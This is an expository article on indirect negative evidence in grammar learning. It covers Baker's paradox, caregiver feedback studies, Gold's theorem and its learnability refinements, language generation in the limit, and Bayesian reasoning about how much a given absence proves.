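# Indirect negative evidence: learning from what data never contains

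## What is indirect negative evidence, and what problem was it meant to solve?

Indirect negative evidence is the absence of something a learner had reason to expect, when the learner takes that absence as a sign that the thing is not allowed. People reason similarly in daily life. If a dog that barks at every stranger stays quiet on the night someone enters the house, the visitor was probably someone the dog knew. *Error and expectation in language learning* (Ramscar, Dye and McCauley, 2013) begins with the Sherlock Holmes version of this case, in which the dog's silence is a clue only because Holmes expected the dog to bark.

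The idea comes from the study of how children learn grammar, where researchers distinguish three kinds of evidence. Positive evidence is examples of what occurs or is allowed. A child who hears "she gave the library the books" learns that English has such sentences. Direct negative evidence is being told or shown that something is not allowed, as when a parent says "not *goed*, *went*". Indirect negative evidence is the absence of a form from what the child hears. A child who hears the verb "donate" many times, but never hears "she donated the library the books", concludes without being corrected that people don't say it.

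### Baker's paradox

Many English verbs of giving fit two constructions, which are sentence patterns paired with meanings. Speakers say both "she gave the books to the library" and "she gave the library the books". "Donate" means nearly the same thing as "give", but it fits only the pattern with "to", and most speakers reject "she donated the library the books". Verbs also differ in whether they can describe causing an event. Speakers say both "the cup broke" and "she broke the cup", which means that she made it break. They say "the baby laughed" but not "she laughed the baby".

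A child who has heard dozens of verbs in both patterns has good grounds for extending the patterns to other verbs, and children do. By the age of three, children who have heard an invented verb in "I pilked the cup to Petey" can say "I pilked Petey the cup", according to *Baker's Paradox IV* (2014), a linguistics blog post that draws on experiments by Conwell and Demuth. They also extend the patterns too far, with errors such as "I said him no". The same post puts these at about 5% of uses, roughly the rate of errors like "goed". *A Semantics-Based Approach to the “no negative evidence” problem* (Ambridge, Pine and colleagues, 2009) gives an example of the same kind of error with a verb like "laugh": "Don't giggle me". Linguists call extending a rule to a case where it does not hold overgeneralisation, and children later stop doing it with these verbs.

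It is hard to explain how a child unlearns a rule that is too general. If a child's grammar is too small and leaves out "she gave the library the books", the child will sooner or later hear such a sentence and can add it. But if the grammar is too large and includes "she donated the library the books", nothing the child hears will contradict the mistake, because every sentence with "donate" fits the oversized grammar as well as the correct one. The linguist C. L. Baker set out this problem in 1979, and it is now known as Baker's paradox. E. M. Gold had already given the general difficulty a mathematical form in 1967. Yang (2015) points out in *Negative Knowledge from Positive Evidence* that the child can't solve the problem by treating every unheard sentence as forbidden, because that would rule out nearly everything a speaker will ever want to say.

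Some errors are easier to unlearn than others. MacWhinney (2004), in *A multiple process solution to the logical problem of language acquisition*, lays out the argument with the standard textbook case, "goed". A child learns to add "-ed", says "goed", and hears nobody rule it out. But adults keep saying "went" exactly where the child would say "goed", and Baker thought such errors benign for that reason. Verbs like "donate" are harder because there is no irregular form to replace "she donated the library the books".

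### Do parents correct grammar?

There would be no paradox if adults reliably told children which sentences were wrong. In 1970, Brown and Hanlon found that explicit feedback, such as "right" or "wrong", did not depend on whether the child's sentence was grammatical. Even when adults do correct children, it may not help much. MacWhinney retells an exchange that David McNeill published in 1966, in which a child said "nobody don't like me" and the mother asked the child to say "nobody likes me". After eight rounds, she asked the child to listen carefully, and the child said "nobody don't likes me".

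From 1984 onwards, several groups found that parents often recast children's sentences, answering "see ball" with "see the ball", and do so more after errors than after correct sentences. Marcus (1993), in *Negative evidence in language acquisition*, replied that this statistical feedback is too weak to use. He calculated that a child would have to repeat a sentence word for word at least 85 times to be reasonably certain from the replies that it was ungrammatical. He added that no form of such feedback reaches all children, at all ages, for all types of error.

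In *Negative Evidence on Negative Evidence*, Morgan, Bonamo and Travis (1995) asked instead whether recasts eliminate errors. They tracked missing articles ("I want piece of it") across more than 9,000 noun uses by three children, as well as errors with auxiliary verbs in questions. More recasts were followed by less grammatical speech, the opposite of what corrections should produce.

*Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence* (Chouinard and Clark, 2003) gave the case for correction some new support. It studied five children aged two to four, three learning English and two learning French. Adults reformulated erroneous utterances significantly more often than they repeated correct ones. The children seemed to notice, since they took up the corrected words in their next turn and objected when the adult had misunderstood them. Chouinard and Clark argue that the child can see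 where the error lies because the adult keeps the child's meaning and changes only the form. If they are right, Marcus's figure of 85 repetitions matters less, since it applies to a learner who knows only that some kinds of reply are more common after errors.

Researchers cannot separate the effects of different kinds of feedback by observing families, because every child receives several kinds at once. They have recently turned to language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next word or word fragment of a text. A trained model can assign a probability to any sentence, or produce new sentences by choosing likely words one after another.

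Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, trained small language models on speech addressed to children, then trained them further with a reward that imitated one type of caregiver response at a time. Rewarding the kinds of sentences whose structure caregivers tend to reuse (the child says "I eat", the adult says "Mommy eats too") raised the estimated chance that a generated sentence was grammatical by 6 to 8 percentage points. Imitating requests for clarification, such as "huh?", raised it by 3 to 5 points. Imitating warm responses, or responses that only stayed on topic, made the models less grammatical. Ordinary caregiver replies therefore seem to contain usable information about grammar. But none of these rewards reliably improved the models on tests that pair a grammatical sentence with a slightly altered ungrammatical one.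 Those tests are closer to the judgement that Baker's paradox is about.

Even if parents corrected every error they heard, their feedback would cover only the errors a child actually makes. Adults confidently reject many sentences they have never tried out on anyone, so their knowledge about those sentences must come from another source.

### Chomsky's suggestion and the answers on offer

In 1981, Noam Chomsky, the linguist most closely associated with the view that much of grammar is innate, described how a learner could get a kind of negative evidence without being corrected. If certain structures fail to turn up in fairly simple expressions, "where they would expect to be found", the learner could select a grammar that excludes them. Clark and Lappin quote the passage in *Another look at indirect negative evidence*.

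Clark and Lappin give the example "he am". A child hears thousands of sentences like "I am hungry" and "he is hungry", but never "he am hungry". Clark and Lappin split the inference into two steps. The child first concludes, from never having heard such sentences, that they are improbable, and then that they are ungrammatical because they are improbable compared with closely related sentences. The comparison matters because low probability alone is weak evidence that a sentence is ungrammatical, since a long grammatical sentence may be rarer than a short mistake.

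Learning from absence is one of three kinds of answer to Baker's paradox. Another is that children have innate restrictions and never consider the oversized grammar. Lasnik and Lidz (2016), in *The Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, discuss a strong candidate for such a restriction. "He" can refer to the turtle in "while he was dancing, the Ninja Turtle ate pizza" but not in "he ate pizza while the Ninja Turtle was dancing". Crain and McKee found that children as young as three respect the difference, though it is hard to imagine a parent explaining it. Russian has the same restriction and another of its own on certain clauses with the word for "while". Kazanina and Phillips found that Russian three-year-olds obeyed the shared restriction but apparently not the Russian one, which they had acquired by five. We would expect this if the shared restriction is innate and the Russian one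 has to be learned, perhaps from absence. Lasnik and Lidz don't treat this as proof, since children may get more chances to notice the first gap than the second.

Innateness seems a less promising explanation for verbs. One proposal was that children are naturally conservative and use a verb only in patterns where they have heard it. Errors like "I said him no" are hard to reconcile with that view, and *Baker's Paradox IV* rejects it for that reason. Bowerman (1983), in *How do children avoid constructing an overly general grammar*, had already compared influential innatist proposals, including Baker's, with records of children's speech.

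Supporters of learning from absence can cite evidence from much simpler learners. Ramscar and colleagues describe a 1968 experiment by Robert Rescorla in which two groups of rats heard the same number of tones followed by a shock. One group also heard extra tones with no shock after them, and those rats froze less when a tone sounded. Since both groups had heard the same number of tones with shocks, the missing shocks must have made the difference.

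Ramscar and colleagues built a model of plural learning on the same principle. It predicted that practice with regular plurals such as "rats" would make younger children say "mouses" more often and older children say it less often. They tested this with a memory task and found the increase in four-year-olds and the decrease in six-year-olds. Perfors, Tenenbaum and Wonnacott (2010) modelled how a learner could work out restrictions on verb patterns from usage statistics. Researchers disagree about which statistics matter. The learner might attend to a competing form such as "made the baby laugh" (statistical preemption), or just to how often it has encountered the verb in other uses (entrenchment).

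Yang defends the remaining answer, that positive examples can mark out the limits of a rule by themselves. His example is "asleep", which, like "awake" and "afraid", can follow a noun and verb ("the cat is asleep") but can't go before a noun ("the asleep cat"). Children hear "wide awake" and "right ahead", much as they hear "right here" and "right in the box", but nobody says "the car is right new". Yang argues that children can tell from this that words like "asleep" belong with words of place. Since words of place don't go before nouns either ("the here delivery"), children extend that restriction to words like "asleep". This assumes that they have already worked out the restriction for "here", so part of the learning problem remains unexplained.

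Yang objects that learning from absence generally requires far too much computation for a child, who would have to compare everything that two rival grammars permit. He also argues that absence can mislead. In 4.3 million words of speech to children, about a year's worth for some of them, the adjective "careful" never appears before a noun, although "a careful driver" is perfectly good English.

### Bayes' rule

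How far a silence should move a learner is a question of probability, and Bayes' rule gives the standard way to work it out. The rule is easiest to use in odds form, which compares two hypotheses directly:

odds after the data = odds before the data × (probability of the data under hypothesis 1 ÷ probability of the data under hypothesis 2)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, both hypotheses predicted the data equally well, and the odds don't change.

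Suppose a child is choosing between two hypotheses about the verb "donate" (the figures here are invented). On the narrow hypothesis, the verb occurs only with "to". On the wide hypothesis, it behaves like "give", and one sentence in five takes the form "donated the library the books". The child has met many verbs that behave like "give", so the odds start at 4 to 1 against the narrow hypothesis. The child then hears ten sentences with "donate", all with "to". The probability of this is 1 under the narrow hypothesis and 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107, under the wide one. The likelihood ratio is about 9.3, so the new odds are 9.3 to 4 in favour of the narrow hypothesis, a probability of roughly 70%. Ten more such sentences would raise it to about 96%.

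This result depends heavily on the assumption that the child expects the missing pattern in one sentence in five. If the child had expected it in only one sentence in fifty, the first ten sentences would have moved the probability from 20% to about 23%.

The calculation also shows why learning from absence still requires some innate knowledge. Bayes' rule can only shift belief among hypotheses the learner can entertain. Lasnik and Lidz point out that a child who cannot represent the structural relation between "he" and "the Ninja Turtle" could hear any number of the turtle sentences and never notice that a reading was missing.

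The same arithmetic applies outside grammar. Engineering designs, program code and tables of measurements also have systematic gaps. Some come from physics or cost, and others from the people who made the records, who have limited strength and avoid some workable designs because they dislike the results. A catalogue of hand tools contains almost nothing too heavy for an adult to hold, even if no page mentions human strength. The wider question is whether a strong learner, given only such records, could infer these people's limits and preferences from what is missing. It would have to distinguish the gaps they caused from all the others, even though a tool too heavy to lift is missing from the catalogue in the same way as one too expensive to buy.

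## Can a rule be learned if no violation is ever shown?

Gold showed in 1967 that for some quite simple collections of languages, no learner that sees only valid sentences can be sure of identifying the right language, however clever it is and however many sentences it sees. The result doesn't prove that children must be born with knowledge of grammar, though people often cite it as proof. It depends on an assumption that makes a sentence's absence worthless as evidence, and later work has explored what happens without that assumption.

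### Gold's setting

Gold treated a language as a set of sentences, and a sentence as any finite string of symbols. The learner has a possibly infinite list of candidate languages and knows that one of them is the target. It then receives sentences of the target one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, but every sentence of the language must appear at least once. After each sentence the learner names a candidate, and nobody tells it whether it is right. It succeeds if its guess is correct from some point on and never changes, even if it can't tell that it has reached that point. Gold called this identification in the limit. A collection of languages counts as learnable only if one learner succeeds on every language in the collection, for every order of sentences.

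Suppose the candidate languages differ only in how many times a speaker may say "very" in a row. L1 allows at most one, as in "very tired", L2 allows up to two, L3 up to three, and so on without end. Another language, L∞, has no limit. Each numbered language contains all the earlier ones, and L∞ contains them all.

A cautious learner could always guess the smallest language that fits what it has heard. This works for every numbered language, but if the target is L∞, the learner will keep raising its guess without ever reaching L∞. A bold learner could guess L∞ from the start. If the target is L3, it will never discover its mistake, because every sentence of L3 is also a sentence of L∞. It is in the same position as the child who thinks that "donate" works like "give".

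In *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, Johnson (2004) sets out the proof that every compromise fails, including jumping to L∞ after the guess has risen ten times. In the proof, an adversary picks the sentences while watching the learner's guesses. It presents sentences from L1 until the learner guesses L1, then adds sentences from L2 until the learner guesses L2, and so on. If the learner follows every time, it fails on L∞, because the full stream covers L∞ and the learner never stops changing its guess. If the learner stops following at some stage, perhaps by settling on L∞ while the sentences are coming from L12, the adversary continues with L12 forever and the learner fails on L12.

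The difficulty in this argument comes entirely from how the candidate languages overlap, not from how complex they are. A learner that always guesses the same language will learn that language, however complex it is. Even an infinite list of languages is easy to learn if no two of them share a sentence. Johnson lists several well-known authors who mistakenly took the theorem to be about complex grammars, or about one naive kind of learner.

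### Telltale examples

In 1980 the computer scientist Dana Angluin worked out exactly which collections of languages are learnable in Gold's sense. Each language needs a telltale set, a finite set of its sentences that no smaller language inside it fully contains. Once the learner has seen a language's telltale set, it can guess that language without the risk that the target is a smaller one inside it. For L3 the single sentence "I am very very very tired" is enough, since L1 and L2 lack it. L∞ has no telltale set, because any finite set of its sentences has a longest run of "very", say forty, and L40 contains the whole set.

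Every finite list of languages meets Angluin's condition. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (Flammarion, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) describes her method for finite lists. The learner sorts the list so that each language comes before any larger language that contains it, then always guesses the first one that fits everything heard so far.

When the list of candidates is infinite, the condition can fail even if the rule is a single prohibition. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari (2025), in *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit*, consider a list where one candidate contains every whole number and each of the others omits exactly one. Any finite set of examples leaves some number unseen, so it also fits the candidate that omits that number. The candidate containing every number therefore has no telltale set, and no learner can reliably tell whether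 everything is allowed or one number is forbidden.

Charikar and his co-authors show that a learner can get further if it can make two guesses at once. One guess is always that every number is allowed. The other is that the first number it hasn't seen, going in a fixed order, is forbidden. If some number is forbidden, all the numbers before it will eventually turn up, and the second guess will settle on that number. But the learner never finds out which of its two guesses is correct. If the list also includes candidates that lack two numbers, even two guesses are not enough.

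### Why silence counts for nothing here

A learner would like to reason that if 7 were allowed, it would have come up by now. In Gold's setting this is never safe. The adversary has to present every valid sentence eventually, but can delay any of them for as long as they like. (Some later models go further: *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026) also covers streams that leave out valid sentences for ever.)

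Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, illustrate the effect of delay with two candidate languages, one containing all strings of letters and the other only those of even length. The learner should guess "even" until it sees an odd-length string, and it will eventually be right. But no number of even-length strings can guarantee that its current guess is right, because the adversary can withhold the odd-length ones past any deadline.

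The philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that children avoid the limits of Gold's theorem by predicting what they will hear and treating failed predictions as negative evidence. Johnson replies that the theorem covers all learners, including a child who does this. For example, a learner might switch to the smaller of two languages after hearing 1,000 sentences in a row that both allow. On a list like the "very" languages, some order of sentences will still keep this learner from learning the right language.

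Johnson doesn't conclude from this that children need an innate grammar. Gold's learner has to handle sentences in every possible order and may take any amount of time. Children only have to handle normal speech, and they finish within a few years, after about 4,280,000 sentences by one estimate. They may also end up with a language slightly different from their parents'. Johnson compares the theorem to Gödel's proof that no calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic, which causes no trouble for people who make calculators. This seems right, but it doesn't explain what ordinary speech has that a sequence chosen by an adversary lacks.

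### Drawing sentences at random

Sentences in ordinary speech occur with fairly stable frequencies. Horning (1969), in *A Study of Grammatical Inference*, assumed that sentences come with probabilities and used Bayes' rule to choose between grammars. Horning wanted a method that would settle on the true grammar with a probability as close to 1 as desired.

The "very" languages show why probabilities help. Suppose that under L∞ half of all remarks about being tired have no "very", a quarter have one, an eighth have two, and so on. One remark in sixteen then has more than three. If the target is L3, a learner who hears a hundred remarks will hear none of these. Under L∞ the probability of that is (15/16)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0016, so their absence is strong evidence against L∞. In the long run the learner settles on the true grammar with probability 1, as long as the learner initially gave it a nonzero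 probability and no other candidate predicts the same frequencies. This assumes strong sampling, meaning that the examples are drawn from the set of allowed sentences.

However, as Clark and Lappin report, Angluin showed in 1988 that random draws make no new collections learnable if the learner knows nothing about the probabilities. An adversary who could have chosen a misleading order can choose misleading probabilities instead. In the "very" example, the adversary could make runs of four or more so rare that even a million remarks without one would be no surprise. According to Charikar and colleagues, a learner's probability of error can fall exponentially as random examples accumulate if the collection meets Angluin's condition, but otherwise no learner can guarantee that the error probability will shrink to zero.

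The learner therefore needs some idea of how often a sentence would occur if it were allowed. In *Language Learning from Stochastic Input*, Kapur and Bilardi (1992) proved that knowing a minimum probability is enough. Their learner can compute this minimum for any sentence in any candidate language. It can then learn, with probability 1, any listable family of languages for which a computer can decide which sentences belong. The minimum probabilities let it reject a language that is too large, because such a language contains sentences that the target lacks, and after enough draws their absence is too unlikely to be chance.

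### From "never heard" to "not allowed"

Clark and Lappin's two steps, from "never heard" to "improbable" and from "improbable" to "ungrammatical", need different justifications. For "improbable", basic probability theory is enough. If a form has probability *p* on each of *n* independent draws, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives:

*p* ≈ ln 20 ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

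If a form has not appeared in *n* independent draws, we can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 3/*n*. Clark and Lappin give the figure as about 1/*n*, which is a rougher guide, because a form with a probability of exactly 1/*n* still has about a 37% chance of not appearing.

Utterances in real conversation aren't independent draws. Answers follow questions, and a visiting relative can change what a child hears for a week. Clark and Lappin acknowledge this but argue that the inference to "improbable" needs only the weaker assumption that observed frequencies quickly approach the true ones.

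Showing that a phrase is ungrammatical is harder than showing that it is improbable. For example, "a careful driver" is good English but never appears in Yang's 4.3 million words of speech to children. If we treat each word as a draw, the 3/*n* bound implies only that the phrase occurs less than about once in 1.4 million words. To conclude that a missing phrase is ungrammatical, the learner also needs a lower bound on the probability of allowed sentences.

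This lower bound can't be the same for every sentence. If each grammatical sentence had a probability of at least one in a billion, there could be at most a billion of them, because probabilities can't add up to more than 1. But a language has no longest sentence, and so no limit on how many sentences it contains. Clark and Lappin propose a lower bound that varies from sentence to sentence. In their simplest version, it falls by a constant factor with each extra word. More realistic versions also account for how common the words are. The learner estimates both the bound and the sentence's probability, and rejects the sentence if its estimated probability is below the estimated bound by more than the combined margin of error.

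As an invented example, suppose one in every 500 sentences a child hears consists of "he is" and an adjective. If sentences like "he am hungry" were allowed, the child might expect to hear them about as often. After 10,000 sentences without any, their probability is below about 3 in 10,000, far less than the expected 20 in 10,000, and the child can reject them. The absence of "he donated eleven accordions" is no evidence against it, because that sentence would be very rare anyway. Clark and Lappin stress that a learner can find out this way only about sentences that would be frequent if they were grammatical. Hearing a sentence once doesn't show that it is allowed either, since children also hear slips of the tongue, songs and other children's mistakes.

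Clark and Lappin argue that some such threshold must exist. Children hear ungrammatical sentences and learn their language anyway. They couldn't do so if two different languages could produce exactly the same frequencies, so the frequencies must determine the language. This argument is convincing, but frequencies could determine a language without there being a threshold for each sentence. A child would also have to estimate the threshold. Clark and Lappin suggest that general mechanisms for detecting unusual frequencies could do this, but they don't prove that a learner with these mechanisms would succeed on any particular family of languages.

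### Producing valid sentences without knowing the language

Language models learn a great deal from text that contains few labelled mistakes, and they produce new, well-formed sentences. To study how this is possible, Kleinberg and Mullainathan kept Gold's setting, including the adversary, but changed the goal from identifying the language to generating sentences in it. From some point on, their learner must produce only valid sentences it hasn't yet seen. They proved that a single algorithm can do this for every list of infinite languages that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, including lists for which identification is impossible.

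Their example with even-length strings shows why generation is easier. A learner that produces only even-length strings is right under both candidates from the start, so it never has to decide between them. With longer lists, it is less obvious which strings are safe to produce. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains that the simplest approach, generating from the first language on the list that fits the examples, fails if a language that is too large comes before the true one, because the generator never moves past it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm instead keeps refining its choice among the languages that still fit, moving to narrower ones until everything it produces lies inside the true language.

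However, the algorithm may end up using only a small part of the language. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) report in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* that a later algorithm by Kleinberg and Wei covers at least half of the target language, measured along a fixed ordering of all strings. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the adversary's examples may already use up the other half. A generator can therefore cover half of a language without error and still be unable to identify it.

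*No-Regret Language Generation* (2026) discusses a case closer to learning prohibitions, in which each language contains everything except a finite set of forbidden items. A generator can succeed by moving down a long list of items until it has passed the last forbidden one. It can't detect when that has happened, so there is no fixed time by which its mistakes are guaranteed to stop. It eventually avoids every forbidden item without learning which items were forbidden.

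Generation also takes less memory than identification. Flammarion and colleagues studied languages that a simple machine with at most *s* internal states can recognise. There are finitely many of these for a given alphabet, so a learner can identify the target, but the memory it needs grows exponentially with *s*. With far less memory, it can still settle on a set that contains only valid strings and includes every valid string longer than 2*s* − 2, though it may miss some shorter ones.

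### What labelled mistakes add

Gold also considered a stream that contains every string, each labeled valid or invalid. Any set of languages that can be numbered is then learnable. The learner guesses the first language in the numbering that agrees with all the labels so far. A counterexample will now eventually rule out any wrong guess, including one that is too large.

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to the false statements that language models produce. Here the "language" is the set of all true statements. A detector receives a stream of true statements and can check whether the model would produce any given statement. It must eventually settle on the correct answer about whether the model ever produces a false one. Karbasi and colleagues proved that this is possible exactly when the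 collection of candidate languages is identifiable in Gold's sense, and most collections are not.

Gold's learner can use its examples to rule out candidate languages that leave out part of the target, but not those that contain all of it and more. The main idea of the proof is that a working detector could rule those out if the learner gave it each candidate as if it were a model's output.

Detection becomes easy if the stream also contains false statements labelled as false. Each false statement will eventually appear with its label, so the detector only has to check whether the model would produce any of the statements labelled false. Karbasi and colleagues conclude that explicit negative examples are "fundamentally necessary" and see this as support for training models on human feedback.

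That conclusion seems too strong. Kapur and Bilardi's learner can identify a language from positive examples alone if it knows the minimum probabilities, and Karbasi and colleagues themselves show how to turn any successful identifier into a detector. So in principle, knowing how often true statements should appear could replace the labels. But nobody knows how often an obscure truth should appear in a model's training text, so labels may still be the only workable option.

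Negative examples can be useful even when they aren't labeled. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that sees pairs of items, exactly one of which is valid, but isn't told which. If the data contain no errors, such pairs are less useful than valid examples. For example, if two candidate languages share no sentences, one valid sentence is enough to tell them apart, but a pair with one sentence from each fits both.

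Pairs can be more useful when the data contain errors. Suppose each candidate language lacks exactly one item. A single mistake can make a stream of supposedly valid examples useless, because the mistake may be the forbidden item, and the stream then contains every item, whichever one is forbidden. With pairs, the forbidden item appears in every correct pair, so the learner can find it by counting how many pairs each item is missing from. This works for any finite number of wrong pairs, even if the learner doesn't know how many there are.

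## How much does a given silence prove?

If finding something would support a hypothesis, failing to find it counts against that hypothesis. Stephens (2011) derives this from Bayes' rule in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* and gives the example of a cabin in the snow. A visiting bear makes tracks more likely, so unmarked snow is more likely if no bear has come, and is therefore evidence that none has. The inference only works if somebody has looked and takes account of everything else they know. If a friend at the cabin covers up any tracks that appear, unmarked snow is equally likely with or without a bear, so it isn't evidence either way.

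As Stephens points out, the argument shows which way belief should move but not how far. The size of the shift depends on how often the missing thing would have turned up.

### Missed opportunities

Suppose that an allowed form would appear with probability *t* at each opportunity, meaning each occasion on which it could have occurred and would have served the speaker's purpose. If the opportunities are independent, the earlier formula for random draws applies:

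probability of *n* omissions in a row, if the form is allowed = (1 − *t*)ⁿ

If the form is forbidden and nobody makes mistakes, the probability of *n* omissions is 1, so the likelihood ratio is (1 − *t*)ⁿ. The earlier calculation about "donate" used this formula, with *t* = 0.2 and *n* = 10.

Suppose a learner starts with even odds and observes 100 omissions. If *t* is 0.05, the likelihood is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, and the probability that the form is allowed drops from 50% to 0.6%. If *t* is 0.01, the likelihood is about 0.37 and the probability only drops to 27%. When *t* is small, (1 − *t*)ⁿ is close to e^(−*nt*), so the likelihood depends almost entirely on *nt*, the number of appearances the learner expected. The learner expected five appearances in the first case and one in the second, so the same 100 omissions are strong evidence in the first case but not in the second.

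Mistakes weaken the evidence somewhat. If speakers use a forbidden form by accident at 1% of opportunities, a long silence is a little surprising even when the form is forbidden. With *t* = 0.05, the likelihood ratio after 100 omissions is (0.95 ÷ 0.99)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.016, so the odds against the form are about 62 to 1, instead of 169 to 1 without mistakes.

### When the rate is uncertain

These calculations assume that the learner knows *t*. A child who has never heard a form can only guess how often people would use it. A common way to express such uncertainty is a Beta distribution, a curve that spreads belief over all the possible values of a probability. The curve Beta(1,19) has a mean of 0.05, but it is highest at zero and has a long tail of higher rates. Its height at *t* is 19(1 − *t*)¹⁸, so the average likelihood of *n* omissions is:

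∫₀¹ (1 − *t*)ⁿ × 19(1 − *t*)¹⁸ d*t* = 19 ÷ (19 + *n*)

If the form is allowed, a learner who is uncertain about its rate *t* gives 100 omissions a probability of 19/119, or about 0.16. Starting from even odds, this learner's probability that the form is allowed drops to 14%, compared with 0.6% for a learner who knows that *t* is exactly 0.05. Both learners expect an average rate of 0.05, but the uncertain one gives about a 17% chance to rates below 0.01, where 100 omissions would be unsurprising.

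The silence also lowers this learner's estimate of how likely the form, if allowed, is to appear at the next opportunity. The estimate starts at 1 in 20 and falls to 1 in 120 after 100 omissions. Each omission is therefore less surprising than the one before, and adds less evidence. The table gives the likelihood of silences of different lengths if the form is allowed.

| Omissions | *t* known to be 0.05 | *t* known to be 0.01 | *t* uncertain, mean 0.05 |
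|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | less than 10⁻²² | 0.00004 | 0.019 |

If we measure evidence by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, every omission adds the same amount when the rate is known, so the evidence grows in proportion to *n*. When the rate is uncertain, the total evidence is ln((19 + *n*) ÷ 19), which grows like the logarithm of *n*. Ten times as many omissions can multiply the odds against the form by at most ten. A learner who is uncertain of the rate needs nearly 3,200 omissions to reach the confidence that a learner who knows the rate reaches after 100.

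*From Novel Combinations to Informative Absence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the general result that, for a curve Beta(*a*, *b*), the likelihood falls roughly in proportion to 1/*n*ᵃ. This depends on the learner taking seriously rates arbitrarily close to zero. If the learner knows that an allowed form has some minimum rate, as Kapur and Bilardi's learner does, the evidence again grows at least in proportion to *n*. If the learner instead thinks that an allowed form has a 10% chance of never being used, the likelihood can never fall below 0.1. Starting from even odds, that learner will give the form at least a 9% chance of being allowed, however long the silence lasts.

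### Do people take expectation into account?

Gaps can be hard to notice because nothing that happens contradicts the general rule. *When something is missing* (Hsu, 2010) gives the example of someone who believes that all pub-goers drink both dark and light beer. If one customer drinks only light beer, every drink they order still fits this belief.

In *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, Hsu, Horng and colleagues (2017) tested whether people judge such gaps sensibly. An event that hasn't happened may not have occurred yet, or it may never occur. In two experiments, they varied how strongly people should expect an absence and asked them to judge the patterns in the data. People treated some absences as coincidences and others as meaningful, in line with a simple Bayesian model in which less probable absences matter more. However, the experiments asked participants for their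 judgements, while a child learning grammar has to notice the gap without being asked.

People reason in a similar way about gaps in their own knowledge. In *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, Gentner and Collins (1981) found that people rate a statement as less likely to be true when they know nothing about it. They are more certain of this inference when the statement is important and they are experts. This makes sense if *t* is the chance that a person would have heard the statement if it were true. A historian of medieval France who has never heard of a great battle there has much better reason to doubt that it happened than a tourist does.

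### The size principle

Besides counting omissions of one particular form, a learner can use the same reasoning to favour a narrow rule over a wide one without listing what is missing. Suppose someone rolls a hidden die three times and calls out 3, 5 and 2. The die has either six sides or twenty. Either die could produce these numbers, but the six-sided die produces this sequence with probability (1/6)³ and the twenty-sided die with (1/20)³, so the rolls favour the six-sided die by about 37 to 1.

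If a hypothesis *H* allows |*H*| equally likely kinds of example, each example that fits it has probability 1/|*H*|, and *n* independent examples that fit it have probability 1/|*H*|ⁿ. Each example that fits both a narrow and a wide hypothesis multiplies the odds in favour of the narrow one by the size of the wide hypothesis divided by the size of the narrow one. This is the size principle, which Regier and Gahl (2004), in *Learning the unlearnable*, take from the model of learning in Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001), *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference*.

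This principle is another form of the omission formula. The twenty-sided die rolls above six with probability 14/20, so *t* is 0.7. The likelihood of three rolls with no number above six is 0.3³, or about 1/37. The examples favour the narrow hypothesis because the wide one predicted numbers above six, and none appeared.

### What does "one" stand for?

Regier and Gahl applied the size principle to a well-known argument for innate grammar. In "I'll play with this red ball and you can play with that one", the word "one" stands for "red ball". But every red ball is also a ball, so the sentence also fits the mistaken idea that "one" just means "ball". Lidz, Waxman and Freedman argued in 2003 that children hear almost nothing that could correct this mistake. They also found that 18-month-olds already seemed to understand "one" correctly, so they concluded that part of this knowledge must be innate.

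Regier and Gahl reply that if "one" meant only "ball", it should sometimes refer to a ball of another colour, and in sentences like this it never does. They gave their model four hypotheses, each with a starting probability of 25%. The correct hypothesis was that "one" stands for "red ball". The other three took it to stand for "ball", but differed about the grammar. If balls come in *c* colours, *n* examples in which "one" refers to a red ball have probability 1 under the correct hypothesis and 1/*c*ⁿ under each of the others. With only two colours, five examples raise the probability of the correct hypothesis to 32/35, or 91%, and with more colours it rises faster.

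A child might hear five examples within a few days. Lidz and his co-authors had found 31 sentences of the right form in 164 hours of recordings, or one every 5.3 hours, so five would take about 26.5 hours of conversation. Regier and Gahl acknowledge that their model has perfect memory, considers very few hypotheses and ignores sentences in which "one" does stand for the noun alone. They claim only that evidence which fits several hypotheses can still favour one of them, and the die example makes that hard to dispute.

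It is less clear whether children could learn "one" this way from everything they hear. Pearl and Mis (2016), in *The role of indirect positive evidence in syntactic acquisition*, counted the relevant sentences in speech to one child, Eve. They estimated that between the ages of 14 and 18 months, a child hears about 242 useful examples like "Look, a red bottle! Oh look, another one!" and about 2,743 with no adjective, like "Look, a bottle! Oh look, another one!"

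These plainer sentences can mislead a learner about grammar. On the standard analysis, "one" stands for a unit that may include an adjective, such as "red bottle", rather than for a bare noun. Units of this kind contained an adjective in 119 of the 465 cases that Pearl and Lidz counted in 2009. A learner that applies the size principle therefore expects to hear some adjectives if "one" stands for the larger unit, so it treats each plain "bottle" as slight evidence that "one" stands for a bare noun. The plain sentences outnumber the useful ones by 11 to 1. In Pearl and Mis's simulations, a learner that used both kinds gave the correct unit a probability of only 25%, compared with 99% for a learner that ignored the plain sentences.

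Perhaps the plain sentences should not count against the larger unit at all. The speaker said "a bottle", so there was no adjective for "one" to include under either hypothesis. A learner who treats these sentences as missed opportunities is using a silence that both hypotheses predict as evidence against the larger unit.

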